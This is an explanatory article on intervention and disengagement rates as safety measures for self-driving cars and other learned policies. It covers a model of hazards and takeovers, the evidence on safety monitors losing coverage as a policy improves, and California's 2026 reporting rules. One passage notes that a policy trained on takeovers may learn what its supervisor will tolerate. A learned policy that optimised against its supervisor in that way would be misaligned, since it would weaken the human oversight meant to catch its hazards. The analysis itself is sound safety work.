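# Disengagement and intervention rates as measures of how safe a learned policy is

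## What an intervention rate is and why it is used

An intervention rate is the number of times a human supervisor takes control from a self-driving car or robot, divided by a measure of operation such as miles driven or hours worked. Companies that test automated vehicles on public roads count these interventions, and California required them to file yearly totals until 2026. Researchers who train robots publish similar figures. Many people who follow the field take a falling rate to mean that safety is improving, but how the rate relates to safety has been disputed for about as long as companies have published it.

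### From one takeover to a rate

Suppose software drives a test car on city streets for a morning while an employee watches from behind the wheel. A delivery van blocks the lane ahead, and the car starts to pull out around it while a cyclist is coming up on the left. The employee brakes and steers back. The car's computer records when autonomous mode ended, along with speed, position and sensor data, and the employee adds a short explanation. An hour later the software can no longer locate the car on its map, so it sounds a chime and drops out of autonomous mode. The employee drives through the next junction and switches the system on again. At noon she turns it off in the company car park, after 50 miles in autonomous mode.

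The program that turned sensor readings into steering and braking is the *policy*, now usually a trained neural network. The employee is the *supervisor*, called the safety driver in a test car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026) described this person in draft rules as someone who monitors the road, supervises the system and can take physical control at any time. When she grabbed the wheel beside the van, she made an *intervention*, also called a takeover.

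A *disengagement* is the end of autonomous mode, whether the driver or the vehicle ends it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In an active disengagement, the driver ends autonomous mode when the vehicle has detected no problem. In a passive one, the vehicle's own subsystems detect a failure or a dangerous situation and end autonomous mode themselves. The van caused an active disengagement, and the lost map position caused a passive one. Switching off in the car park also ended autonomous mode, but hardly anyone would want to include it in a safety statistic. The legal definition in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* excluded such cases, because it covered only detected failures and takeovers that safe operation required.

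The morning's drive therefore had two events in 50 miles, or 4 per 100 miles. An analyst who wants to count only the supervisor's own decisions would drop the passive event and get 2 per 100 miles. A company divides the total number of events across all its cars by their total miles. For a robot arm in a laboratory, the rate may be per hour, per step or per episode, where an episode is one attempt at a task.

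In practice, the count depends mostly on the human's decisions. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, found that drivers initiated on average 86 percent of the disengagements in California's 2022 and 2023 reports, some of them as a precaution.

The denominator of an intervention rate needs as much care as the numerator. It measures *exposure*, the amount and kind of operation over which someone counts events, and a change in the kind can outweigh a real improvement in the policy. Suppose one version of a policy drives 9,000 dry miles with one takeover per 1,000 miles and 1,000 wet miles with ten per 1,000, for a total of 19 takeovers in 10,000 miles. Its successor needs half as many takeovers per mile in either condition, so the company sends it out in the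 rain more often, for 6,000 wet miles and 4,000 dry ones. The successor has 32 takeovers in 10,000 miles, so its overall rate is about two thirds higher even though it is the better policy in both conditions.

Exposure also includes whether anyone was there to intervene. In *driverless operation*, no human in the vehicle is ready to take over. A total that mixes driverless and supervised driving is hard to use for either. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reported Tesla's ten-million-mile total and noted that it was unclear whether it included supervised operation, or testing from before paid rides began.

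### Why testers count takeovers

People ultimately care about crashes, but too few happen during development to work with. Khan and colleagues cite a study of California testing between September 2014 and November 2018, in which the cars drove 3,669,472 miles, had 124 crashes and disengaged 159,840 times. That is a crash about every 30,000 miles and a disengagement about every 23 miles. Two testers accounted for about 147,000 of the disengagements, so the average does not represent a typical fleet. Excluding those disengagements but keeping all 124 crashes still leaves about a hundred disengagements per crash.

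Small fleets drive too few miles for crash counts to measure safety, but they can still record many disengagements. According to *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* (Harris, 2017), only two of the nine companies that tested on California's roads in 2016, Waymo and Cruise, drove more than 5,000 miles. A report on safety arguments for autonomous systems (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) gives an estimate of 4.7 crashes per million miles for cars across the United States in 2018. At that rate, a fleet that drove 5,000 miles would expect about one fortieth of a crash, so a year without one would be compatible with a policy as safe as an average driver or one ten times worse. Bosch drove just 983 miles in 2016 but reported over 1,400 disengagements.

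Large counts also vary less by chance, relative to their size. If events occur independently, a count typically varies by about its square root, so a fleet that expects 400 takeovers will usually see between 360 and 440. If the next software version has 200 on the same routes with the same drivers, the drop is too large to be explained by chance. A fall from one crash to none is almost no evidence of a change, and establishing a low crash rate by driving alone takes an enormous number of miles.

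*Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), a RAND Corporation study commissioned by Uber's self-driving unit, uses safety engineers' distinction between lagging and leading measures. Lagging measures count actual harm, such as crashes and injuries, while leading measures count behaviour that tends to come before harm. Leading events happen more often, so they support comparisons at lower mileage and can give earlier warning. The study's leading measures include disengagements, traffic infractions and roadmanship, which is the ability to drive without creating danger and to respond well to danger that others create. Roadmanship is arguably closer to what one wants to know, but the study concedes that it is complicated to define. A takeover is timestamped in the car's log and can be counted without defining good driving. RAND's shorter companion piece,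 *The New AV Challenge* (2018), calls disengagements a widely used measure, but an imperfect one because drivers differ in their aversion to risk and get different instructions from their companies.

Besides being convenient, intervention rates are useful because many takeovers are near misses. Near misses have long been a good source of learning in safety work because they expose a flaw before it has hurt anyone. Zhao and colleagues, otherwise severe critics of the rate, fully agree that near misses help to gauge how far a system with no accidents still is from its target and let engineers correct faults early. Bloomfield and colleagues give a rough figure from Google's and Waymo's own simulations, in which about one in five of the manual disengagements the company reported would have ended in a collision if the driver had done nothing. If that is even approximately right, takeover reports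 contain a good number of prevented crashes, each with full sensor recordings. For a developer with thousands of hours of uneventful driving, takeovers are one of the better ways to find the minutes worth watching.

Khan and colleagues sorted the causes that companies gave for disengagements in 2022 and 2023. Of the disengagements with a known cause, about 24 percent came from wrong predictions of what other road users would do, 21 percent from planning and 17 percent from perception. The rest came from system faults, control, localisation and a few outside causes. Engineers can act on a breakdown like this, but only 4 percent of the reports carried a distinct description, and the researchers warn that their categories generally name the function that fell short rather than the root cause.

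Intervention rates can also help with planning. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues took models of how software failures decline over time and fitted them to 51 months of Waymo's published disengagements. The models forecast later disengagements well. A company can use such a forecast to decide how many cars and drivers it needs next year, but the same researchers argue that nobody should use it to decide whether the car is safe enough.

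### Three questions and one number

That warning makes sense because people try to answer three different questions with an intervention rate. The first is whether the policy is improving, which compares the policy with its own past. The second is whether testing with a supervisor on board is safe for everyone else on the road, which concerns the policy and supervisor working together. The third is whether the policy would be safe without a supervisor, which concerns the policy alone.

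According to Harris, Waymo's rate fell from 0.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016, which is good evidence of improvement, provided that the driving and the method of counting stayed much the same. None of the disengagements that Waymo or any other company reported for 2016 resulted in an accident, so the car and driver together had apparently protected the public on those occasions. But Waymo also simulated what its cars would have done without the drivers, and concluded that in nine cases the car would have hit an obstacle or another road user.

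Nine simulated collisions in 635,868 miles is about 14 per million miles, three times the American average that Bloomfield and colleagues cite. The comparison is rough because a simulated collision may be a scrape that no one would have reported, Waymo's streets were not average streets, and the company ran the simulations itself. Still, it would be hard to conclude from that figure that the cars of 2016 were ready to drive alone, while the fourfold fall in the headline disengagement rate could easily give that impression. Simulated collisions went from 13 to nine while mileage grew by half, so the collision rate fell by a little more than half, compared with three quarters for the disengagement rate. With counts this small, the difference may be due to chance.

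The rate can track improvement with very little data. Cruise's cars drove fewer than five miles in June 2015 and over 2,000 in September 2016, and Harris reports that their rate fell from over 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles to under 3. Both rates are based on a handful of events, but chance alone could not plausibly explain so large a fall, although a change of streets could account for some of it. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues agree that a falling frequency reflects how well the system is learning, but say it does not mean that the system is safe.

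Testing can even be safer when the intervention rate is higher. If two companies test identical policies, but one tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt and the other tells them to wait until they are sure, the first will report more interventions and put the public at less risk. *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, a post on the blog of Brad Templeton, a longtime commentator on self-driving cars, explains that prototypes are expected to make mistakes and that safety drivers normally keep those mistakes from endangering anyone. Templeton's *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019) criticizes the state for measuring the quality of the prototypes when the public's interest lay in the safety of the testing. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues make a similar recommendation in milder terms, and treat progress in development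 as a matter for the developer.

Whether the policy would be safe alone is the most important of the three questions for anyone deciding on a driverless service, and the one the intervention rate is least able to answer. Each takeover cuts off the events that would have shown what the policy would do alone. The rate also omits dangerous moments that the supervisor missed and that ended harmlessly by luck, and it cannot be measured once the supervisor leaves the car. *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*, a 2026 account of robotaxi rides in San Francisco, describes nearly flawless rides with Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, but Tesla's California cars had safety drivers, and performance with safety drivers does not necessarily predict performance without them. The author instead trusts evidence from large driverless services, such as the more than 270 million driverless miles that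 Waymo claimed through July 2026. A new company has no such evidence before it launches, which partly explains why people keep using takeovers instead.

### Takeovers as training material

A developer can train a learned policy, unlike older machinery, on the same takeovers used to measure it. The seconds after a takeover show what a competent human did in a situation that the policy was handling badly, so the developer can add them to the training data and teach the policy to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial from numerical rewards, the developer can instead reduce the reward each time the supervisor steps in, so that training favours behaviour that leads to fewer interventions. Both are sensible uses of the supervisor's time, but they mean that the developer is using interventions both to train the policy and to evaluate it. A policy trained on last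 month's takeovers should need fewer of them this month. The fall may come from better driving, or from having learned those particular streets and what that supervisor will tolerate, and the rate alone does not show which. The second possibility is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people or algorithms optimise it.

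## How hazards and supervisors' decisions make up the rate

Most takeovers that matter require the policy to get into trouble and the supervisor to notice and act. Supervisors also take over when nothing is wrong. An intervention rate counts both kinds of takeover, so it can fall while the policy stays as dangerous as before, or rise while the policy improves.

### A small model

A *hazard* is a situation that the policy creates or mishandles and that could end in harm if nobody acted. Let *h* be the number of hazards per 10,000 miles. The supervisor intervenes in a share *s* of them, which is the *detection rate*. A takeover with no hazard present is a *precautionary intervention*, and *f* is the number of these per 10,000 miles. Finally, *c* is the chance that a hazard ends in a crash if nobody intervenes. Then, per 10,000 miles:

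- intervention rate: *I* = *h*·*s* + *f*
- crashes without a supervisor: *h*·*c*
- crashes under supervision: *h*·(1 − *s*)·*c*

The employee who braked for the cyclist in the earlier example added one event to *h*·*s*. If the car had already been about to stop for the cyclist, the same braking would have counted toward *f*, and the log might have looked much the same. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of everyday driving with driver-assistance systems, reports a similar limit in its data. A disengagement may follow a driver's input, a cancellation or a system exit, and the timing of the inputs does not always show which one started it.

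The intervention rate includes neither the chance of a crash, *c*, nor missed hazards. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) separates such quantities for automatic monitors, which raise an alert when they judge a learned component's output hazardous. It defines a safety gain (how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it), a residual hazard (the danger that remains despite the monitor) and an availability cost (the operation lost to needless alerts). For a human supervisor in this model, the safety gain is *h*·*s*·*c*, the residual hazard is *h*·(1 − *s*)·*c*, and the availability cost grows with *f*. The intervention rate therefore adds interventions that produce the safety gain to those that produce the availability cost, and omits the residual hazard.

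For simplicity, the model assumes that each hazard leads to at most one takeover, and it does not count passive disengagements. The chance *c* is the same for hazards that supervisors catch and those they miss. Precautionary takeovers do no harm, and a detected hazard is always averted. *TreeIRL* (2025), a paper on a planner for city driving, goes further and treats on-road collisions as always zero, because the safety driver will take over before one occurs. It therefore counts takeovers for unsafe behaviour instead, which is equivalent to setting *s* to 1 in the model.

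An accident in October 2018 shows how the assumptions about takeovers can fail. A Waymo test car was travelling at about 21 mph in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began moving into its lane to get around a truck. In its collision report, Waymo (2018) wrote that the test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and began changing lanes to the right. The test car collided with a motorcycle that was overtaking on that side at about 28 mph. According to Waymo's *The Very Human Challenge of Safe Driving* (2018), the driver had not seen the motorcyclist, who was injured. Digital Trends quotes Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, as saying that in simulation the software would have slowed, moved over slightly within its lane and avoided a collision.

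That result comes from the company's simulation of its own product. If the simulation is right, the policy would have handled the situation, the takeover belongs in *f*, and the takeover caused the crash. The model can allow for this by giving every takeover a small chance *q* of causing a crash, which adds *q*·*I* to the crashes under supervision. If *q* were one in a thousand, a nervous supervisor who took over 100 times per 10,000 miles would cause a crash every 100,000 miles on average. So telling supervisors to take over at the first doubt makes testing safer only up to a point. The cases below assume *q* is zero.

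### The same policy with half the interventions

The numbers in this table are hypothetical, and all rates are per 10,000 miles.

| Test programme | *h* | *s* | *f* | Intervention rate | Missed hazards | Crashes without a supervisor, if *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 0.95 | 5 | 14.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Same policy, more relaxed supervisor | 10 | 0.6 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Better policy, more cautious supervisor | 5 | 0.95 | 12 | 16.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

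With the relaxed supervisor, the intervention rate falls by half although the policy is the same. Missed hazards rise from 0.5 to 4, so the testing is eight times as dangerous for everyone else on the road. At *c* = 0.1, crashes under supervision rise from one per 200,000 miles to one per 25,000. A small programme could easily drive for months with an excellent-looking intervention rate before a crash revealed the difference.

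A company can move *s* and *f* in this direction by instruction. Tesla trained test drivers on a "critical intervention" team to wait as long as possible before taking over, according to Electrek's summary of a Business Insider report based on interviews with nine test drivers. If a driver took over because a situation had become uncomfortable, supervisors would say it was too soon, according to The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*. One former driver told the reporters that he had to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking. These are drivers' accounts, and they include no intervention rates. But waiting will generally lower *f*, because some worrying situations resolve themselves, and it leaves less time to avert the real hazards. The engineers learn more about what the software does without intervention, and the rate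 falls without any change to the software.

The cautious supervisor produces the opposite error, because the intervention rate is about 16 percent higher than the baseline even though the policy has half as many hazards. A company might see this after hiring new drivers, or after an accident elsewhere made everyone nervous. If a regulator or investor ranked the three programmes by intervention rate, the one with the relaxed supervisor would come first, and the one with the cautious supervisor, which has the best policy, would come last.

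Even when supervisors behave identically, a policy with a lower intervention rate can be more dangerous if its hazards are more severe. Suppose one policy has 4 hazards per 10,000 miles, mostly fast approaches to red lights, and half of them would end in a crash. Another has 10, mostly clumsy merges at low speed, and a tenth of them would end in a crash. Without a supervisor, the red-light policy would crash twice per 10,000 miles and the merging policy once. With *s* at 0.95 and *f* at 5 for both, the red-light policy has an intervention rate of 8.8 and the merging policy 14.5. The red-light policy has the lower rate but would crash twice as often, with or without a supervisor. "Crash" here covers anything from a scraped bumper to a death, so even *h*·*c* is a crude measure of harm.

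### How a better policy can weaken its supervisor

Zhao and colleagues state that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator. They begin by arguing that imperfect human supervisors introduce two kinds of error into the data. False positives are takeovers that were not needed to avoid danger, such as when a driver doubts that the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern or finds the ride uncomfortable. False negatives are dangerous situations that neither the vehicle nor the driver recognised and that, by luck, had no noticeable consequence. In the model, false positives are *f*, and false negatives are the part of *h*·(1 − *s*) that does not end in a crash.

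An analyst could allow for these errors if they were constant, but Zhao and colleagues argue that the supervisor's ability to supervise changes along with the policy. When the policy improves, drivers will probably pay less attention to the road, so they will be less likely to notice danger. They will also trust the car more, so they will be slower to believe that it needs their help. Either effect lowers *s*, and more trust should lower *f* as well. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly argue in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) that the rate may fall as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if nobody has changed the system.

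So a real improvement in the policy can set off two further declines in the rate that don't reflect the policy's performance. Suppose hazards in the baseline programme fall from 10 to 5, and the supervisor relaxes, so that *s* drops from 0.95 to 0.85 and *f* from 5 to 2. The intervention rate falls from 14.5 to 6.25, or 57 percent, which overstates the 50 percent reduction in hazards. Missed hazards rise from 0.5 to 0.75, so the public is at greater risk during the test than before. If the detection rate had fallen only to 0.9, missed hazards would have stayed at 0.5. A drop of five percentage points is therefore enough to cancel the benefit of halving the hazards, as long as nothing else catches what the supervisor misses.

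Zhao and colleagues infer this effect but do not measure it in drivers. They cite Koopman and Osyk (2019), who conclude from the same concern in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that a company arguing its road testing is safe has to account for the failures it expects and for how effective its supervisors are in practice, given that pattern of failures. A detection rate measured on one version of the software may not hold for a later version.

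The detection rate, *s*, can fall even if the supervisor stays just as alert. Suppose 8 of the 10 baseline hazards are obvious and she catches all of them, while the other 2 are subtle and she catches three quarters of them. She catches 9.5 out of 10, so *s* is 0.95. If engineers then fix 6 of the obvious hazards, she catches 3.5 out of 4 and *s* falls to 0.875, because the remaining hazards are harder to catch on average. She still misses 0.5 hazards per 10,000 miles, so supervised testing is no safer even though the policy is much better.

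Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found a stronger version of this effect. A neural network drove a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, while a separate monitor detected obstacles from laser range measurements and triggered emergency braking. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios. They first let each version drive alone until it crashed or arrived. Then they replayed the trips with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before a crash. Their coverage measure, the share of crashes the monitor prevented, corresponds to *s* in the model, except that it counts only successful interventions.

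In the setting with twice the usual number of vehicles, the network alone improved from 0.69 crashes per kilometre at the second stage to 0.51 at the fifth. Coverage fell from 0.75 to 0.60, so crashes with the monitor active rose by 18 percent, from 0.69 × 0.25 = 0.1725 per kilometre to 0.51 × 0.40 = 0.204. The crashes that the monitor prevented, which equal the network's crash rate times the coverage, fell from about 0.52 to 0.31 per kilometre. Even an intervention rate with no false alarms would therefore have shown a 41 percent improvement while the car as a whole became more dangerous.

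The same reversal appeared, more weakly, in the other three traffic settings. For the total to rise, the fifth version must have had more of the crashes that the monitor could not prevent. Removing easy cases cannot explain the rise, since it left the number of misses unchanged in the example of obvious and subtle hazards. Boredom and misplaced trust cannot explain it either, because the monitor was a program.

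These figures are a weak basis for generalising, because a car that crashes every kilometre or two is very different from one on a public road, and all five versions came from a single course of training. The fifth version with its monitor was still safer than the first. Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. The effect's existence is enough to rule out measuring the supervisor once and multiplying by the latest hazard rate. Using the second version's coverage for the fifth would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39 percent, averaged over the four settings.

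### When a falling rate does mean fewer hazards

The rate is still useful for comparing versions of a policy if *s* and *f* are known to stay the same. The change in the rate is then *s* times the change in *h*, so the rate falls exactly when hazards fall, and nobody needs to know the values of *s* and *f*. The percentage fall in the rate will be smaller than the percentage fall in hazards, because the precautionary part does not shrink. If hazards in the baseline programme fall from 10 to 5 and nothing else changes, the rate falls from 14.5 to 9.75, which is a drop of about a third rather than a half. To conclude that the policy would also crash less often on its own, one needs *c* to be stable too.

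Zhao and colleagues' verdict is therefore a little too strong about what the rate could show under controlled conditions. It seems right as a warning about published rates, because those conditions are hard to meet. In the baseline programme, one fewer precautionary takeover per 10,000 miles or a drop in *s* from 0.95 to 0.85 lowers the rate about as much as removing one hazard does. A year of staff turnover or a revised training manual could plausibly cause either.

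Instead of keeping *s* and *f* stable, an analyst can measure them and solve the formula for hazards, which gives *h* = (*I* − *f*)/*s*. For the relaxed supervisor in the table, this is (7 − 1)/0.6, or 10 hazards, and for the cautious one it is (16.75 − 12)/0.95, or 5, which restores the correct ranking. Errors in *s* or *f* carry over to *h*. An analyst who correctly measured the relaxed supervisor's *f* but assumed that *s* was still 0.95 would get 6.3 hazards and report a 37 percent improvement that had not happened.

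Measuring *f* requires deciding whether there was a hazard at each takeover. Counterfactual simulation, which replays a takeover in software without the human's action, can help with this and with estimating *c*. Waymo used it in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) to report takeovers that would otherwise have ended in contact with another road user. The detection rate is harder to measure because a missed hazard leaves no takeover to examine, so someone has to search the rest of the driving for it. Zhao and colleagues say that a usable log would need spurious events removed and undetected hazards added. They think better monitoring and log analysis might achieve this.

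A guaranteed minimum for *s* puts an upper limit on *h*. Since *f* cannot be negative, *h* can be at most *I*/*s*. Bloomfield and colleagues give 76 disengagements per million miles as the lowest rate that any manufacturer achieved in California in 2019. If that company's drivers caught at least half of all hazards and it counted every such takeover, its cars met at most 152 hazards per million miles. The earlier comparisons assumed that ordinary cars have 4.7 crashes per million miles. To be sure from these figures that the company's cars would crash no more often than that on their own, one would have to show that at most about 3 percent of hazards lead to a crash. Bloomfield and colleagues remark that a safety requirement based on disengagements looks feasible at first sight, but it would depend heavily on *s* and *c*, which cannot be determined from the disengagement count alone.

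Exposure also has to be stable, because all four quantities depend on where and why the car is driving. Bloomfield and colleagues expect fewer disengagements on controlled-access highways than on crowded city streets, and a different rate when a company is testing a new component than when it is gathering data on a finished system. If the company records the driving conditions, an analyst can compare two versions on the same mix of miles. In the earlier example of wet and dry roads, the predecessor would have needed 64 takeovers on the successor's rainier mix of miles, twice the successor's 32. This correction works only if supervisors are as watchful and cautious in each type of weather as they were with the predecessor.

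## What California made companies report, and why it stopped in 2026

The best-known intervention rates come from yearly reports that California required of companies testing self-driving cars. The reports gave outsiders the number of takeovers and miles driven, but not the supervisors' detection rate or the rate of precautionary takeovers, which an analyst would need to infer hazards from takeovers. The reporting rule also left companies considerable freedom to decide which takeovers to count. In April 2026 the state replaced it with requirements for several narrower reports.

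### The old rule

California's testing regulations took effect on 16 September 2014, according to the history note in *Section 227.00* of the California Code of Regulations. Under *Section 227.50*, every manufacturer with a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads had to send the Department of Motor Vehicles an annual summary of its disengagements. The summary covered the twelve months to 30 November and was due by 1 January. A company's first summary ran from the date its permit was issued to 30 November of the following year, so a company that received its permit in January could test for almost two years before filing one.

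For cars with a driver, the rule counted deactivations of autonomous mode when a failure in the technology was detected, and takeovers "when the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the driver to disengage and take manual control immediately. For driverless cars, it counted deactivations required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

For each disengagement, the company had to report the type of road, whether a driver was on board, whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it, and a plain-language account of the cause. The company also listed the autonomous miles each car had driven each month, but the rule did not require it to break those miles down by road type or weather. If a company reported 40 disengagements on city streets, readers could not tell how many city miles it had driven, so they could not make the correction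 for exposure described earlier. Companies also did not have to estimate what would have happened without the takeover.

The rule left room for judgement mainly in the word "requires". In the earlier example, an employee braked when her car pulled out toward a cyclist. Suppose engineers replay the event and find that the software would have braked half a second later and missed the cyclist by a metre. Safe operation required her to act given what she knew, but perhaps not in hindsight. The rule did not specify whose view counted, or whether the company should decide at the moment of the takeover or after studying the recording.

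The choice can change the reported total more than tenfold. The baseline programme in the earlier table had 10 hazards per 10,000 miles, of which the supervisor caught 95 percent, and 5 precautionary takeovers. If the company reports every takeover that the supervisor thought necessary, and she thought all of them were, it reports 14.5 per 10,000 miles. If it leaves out those that a replay shows to be precautionary, it reports 9.5. If it takes "requires" to mean that a crash would otherwise have followed, and one hazard in ten would have led to one, it reports about 1. Each reading of the rule is arguable. Companies did not settle on one, and Apple changed its own counting rule between reports.

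The department knew that reporting was uneven. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for an earlier set of rules on testing without a driver records a comment encouraging it to give manufacturers more direction, so that their reports of disengagements and crashes would be more specific and consistent. A tighter definition would have improved the reports with fairly little extra work, since companies were already collecting the data.

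The rule also applied only to testing. California licenses commercial service under separate deployment regulations, which did not require disengagement reports. When a company moved its most mature cars from a testing permit to a deployment permit, their miles no longer appeared in the reports. The cars still in testing might be running new software or driving in a new city, so a company's published rate could rise because its most mature cars had moved into commercial service. Comparisons between companies had the same problem, because a newcomer reported on its whole fleet while an established operator reported only on the cars still in testing.

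### Critics and defenders

In comments on proposed changes to the regulations, RSI Coalition (2017) argued that the disengagement section was unrelated to safe operation and beyond the department's legal authority. It made the same objection to rules on dealings with local authorities and on liability in driverless testing. The argument was mainly about the department's powers and did not depend on how well disengagements track danger.

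The companies with the most test miles later criticized the measure itself. In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise and its chief technology officer at the time, argued in a post called *The Disengagement Myth* that disengagements do not meaningfully indicate whether a vehicle is ready for commercial use, because drivers also take over out of caution, preference or courtesy to other road users. The following month Waymo objected that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities and did not distinguish Waymo from its competitors.

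Both companies had an interest in less reporting, but their published rates were low, so they were not simply excusing bad results. They were right that the count includes precautionary takeovers, and readers had no reliable way to subtract these using the reports. The reports still had some use, because Vogt's objection allows that in some takeovers the car really was about to do something dangerous, and those are worth knowing about even if they are a minority.

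Journalists used the annual reports to rank companies. Templeton objected that this could make testing more dangerous for the public, because a company under pressure to improve its rank would have a reason to tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

This argument is about incentives, and showing that companies acted on them would take evidence of what they told their drivers before and after the rankings appeared. Still, the incentive is plain enough that a regulator should not want to create it. The argument is strongest against publishing a single number per company. It is much weaker against letting the regulator see the individual events, and a regulator that saw them could ask why a company's drivers took over so late.

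Twenty companies had to file reports for 2017. Consumer advocates valued the reports because little else was public. In 2018, Consumer Watchdog argued that crash and disengagement reports gave the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology", according to Automotive Testing Technology International. The group wanted companies to keep making similar disclosures once they deployed their cars, and it criticised the state's new deployment rules for not requiring public reports of all crashes.

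It also claimed that the disengagement reports showed the technology was not safe enough to operate without a human ready to take control. The counts alone could not support that claim, since a high rate may only reflect nervous drivers. The descriptions of the disengagements were better evidence, because a company that reported its car misjudging other traffic had admitted a specific weakness, however many disengagements it had in total.

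The better defence of the reports is that they let outsiders check things. They supplied the mileage researchers needed to turn California's collision reports into crash rates, and the data for Khan and colleagues' breakdown of causes and Zhao and colleagues' forecasts. Even critics of the disengagement rate relied heavily on data the rule had made public.

Assembly Bill 3061, introduced in California's 2023–2024 session, would have required manufacturers to report collisions and disengagements in autonomous mode on public roads during both testing and deployment, according to LegiPlex's summary. Reporting would have started on 31 July 2025 and continued at least once a year. The bill would have closed the deployment exemption, but wider reporting alone would not have made companies' counts comparable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

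### From more reporting to none

The department was planning to collect more disengagement data at that point. In October 2024, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2024), welcomed a draft that would require disengagement and mileage reports monthly instead of yearly and add reporting duties for companies with deployment permits. Fourteen months later, the department proposed dropping disengagement reports.

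The formal process began on 25 April 2025, when the department published a full draft and invited comments until 9 June. The draft still had a section on disengagements, renumbered 227.56. SFMTA (2025), writing with San Francisco's police and fire departments, supported provisions on reporting other events, including crashes and immobilized vehicles. Manufacturers, consumer and privacy advocates, and local transport agencies attended a public hearing on 10 June.

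The reversal came in a revised text open for comment from 3 to 18 December 2025. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, commenters wanted companies to report system failures instead of disengagements, to avoid burdensome over-reporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The draft deployment rules already defined such a failure, and the department added that definition to the testing rules. It received 200 comments on the December text, according to its *DMV Opens Second 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty* (2026). A second revision, open for comment until 5 February 2026, delayed the start of the new data reporting but did not restore the disengagement reports.

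The California DMV announced the final rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It presented system failures, immobilizations and hard braking as new safety metrics. The rules also opened the state to heavy autonomous trucks and let police issue notices of traffic violations to manufacturers.

In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, the California DMV said it no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful metric of safety performance. It accepted the argument, made in many industry comments, that disengagements, immobilizations and system failures all capture similar scenarios, in which the automated system stops driving. The commenters claimed that, of the three, disengagements had the least direct connection with safety, because they often happen for discretionary or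 routine reasons, particularly with a driver on board. The department also noted that the industry collectively opposed expanding disengagement reports.

The point about discretionary takeovers is sound, and researchers with no permits at stake had made it years before. The claim of overlap is much weaker. Drivers initiated most of the reported disengagements, generally while the system was still driving and perhaps because it was driving badly. Reports of systems that stopped working will miss many of these disengagements, including some of the most dangerous.

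The department also described its old rule inaccurately when it wrote that Section 227.50 had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The rule was narrower than that, because companies never had to report switching off autonomous mode in their own car park, and they had to report a purely precautionary takeover only on a broad reading of the word "requires" in the rule.

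The description may fit what some companies did, since Khan and colleagues found precautionary takeovers in the reports. But if companies were reporting events that the definition excluded, the department could have clarified the definition or had them mark precautionary takeovers. Instead, it replaced the category to remove the noise, and lost reports of some real hazards as a result.

Industry comments also shaped other parts of the package. SFMTA objected that the department had accepted industry arguments when it dropped a requirement for an outside indicator to show emergency workers when autonomous mode was on. Industry support does not make a change wrong, but the companies that would file the new reports had also argued for the definition those reports use, and that definition matters a great deal.

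### The new reports

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the final text. It replaces the yearly disengagement report with four streams of data, which companies submit monthly.

| Report | Type of testing | What a company must report |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | With a driver | Each takeover in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably |
| Vehicle immobilization | Driverless | Each stop in an active travel lane after which the car cannot continue and someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the scene or remotely |
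| Braking event | Both | Each time the system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more |
| Mileage | Both | Autonomous miles for each car, separated by type of permit |

Companies must also give the state the reports they file with the federal road safety agency about crashes in California. If the federal government rescinds its reporting order, the state will keep applying the June 2025 version. Not all of the new reporting therefore depends on takeovers, which is an advantage over the old rule.

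The reports also affect permits. Before a company can test light vehicles without a driver, it must complete 50,000 autonomous miles with one and submit its system failures, braking events and crash reports from the previous year. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles. The company must also describe its *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The application rules set no maximum number of system failures, so the department has to weigh the count alongside the rest of the application. That is probably wise, because the count depends heavily on what qualifies as a "malfunction".

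### When a bad decision is not a malfunction

The rule's full term for a system failure is "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". It means a malfunction in the automated driving system, or in another vehicle system, that prevents the automated system from reliably performing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. A frozen computer or a failed sensor clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether a learned policy's dangerous decision does when every component is working.

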